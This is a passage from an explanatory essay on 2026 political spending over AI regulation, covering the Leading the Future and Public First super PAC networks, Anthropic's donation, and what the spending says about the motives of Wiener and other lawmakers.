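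The networks spent $21.3 million of the primary money on a single New York primary. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost that race in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarized Sledge's further finding that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If so, the public knows less about some of this spending than it knew about Andreessen Horowitz's interests in 2024.

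Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it had entered in November, according to Gage. Its biggest bet was on the losing Senate candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats did well across the country, so these defeats don't show how much AI money can achieve in an ordinary year.

The growth of Public First makes it harder to describe the money behind AI regulation as purely ideological. In 2024 the best-documented funding for supporters of regulation came from a foundation. By 2026 one of the largest donors was Anthropic, a company worth close to $1 trillion that the proposed rules would govern. Its $40 million donation is about 0.004 percent of that value, so even a slight commercial advantage from favorable rules would repay it. The donation gives critics a better reason to ask about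 commercial motives now, but it doesn't show what anyone wanted in 2024.

Wiener has benefited from this spending. He won a seat in the House of Representatives in November 2026 with support from the Public First network, and he may vote there on rules for Anthropic. The support came two years after SB 1047, so it is a poor explanation for why he wrote that bill. But anyone who distrusted Lofgren's letter because of her donors has a similar reason to read Wiener's next AI bill closely.
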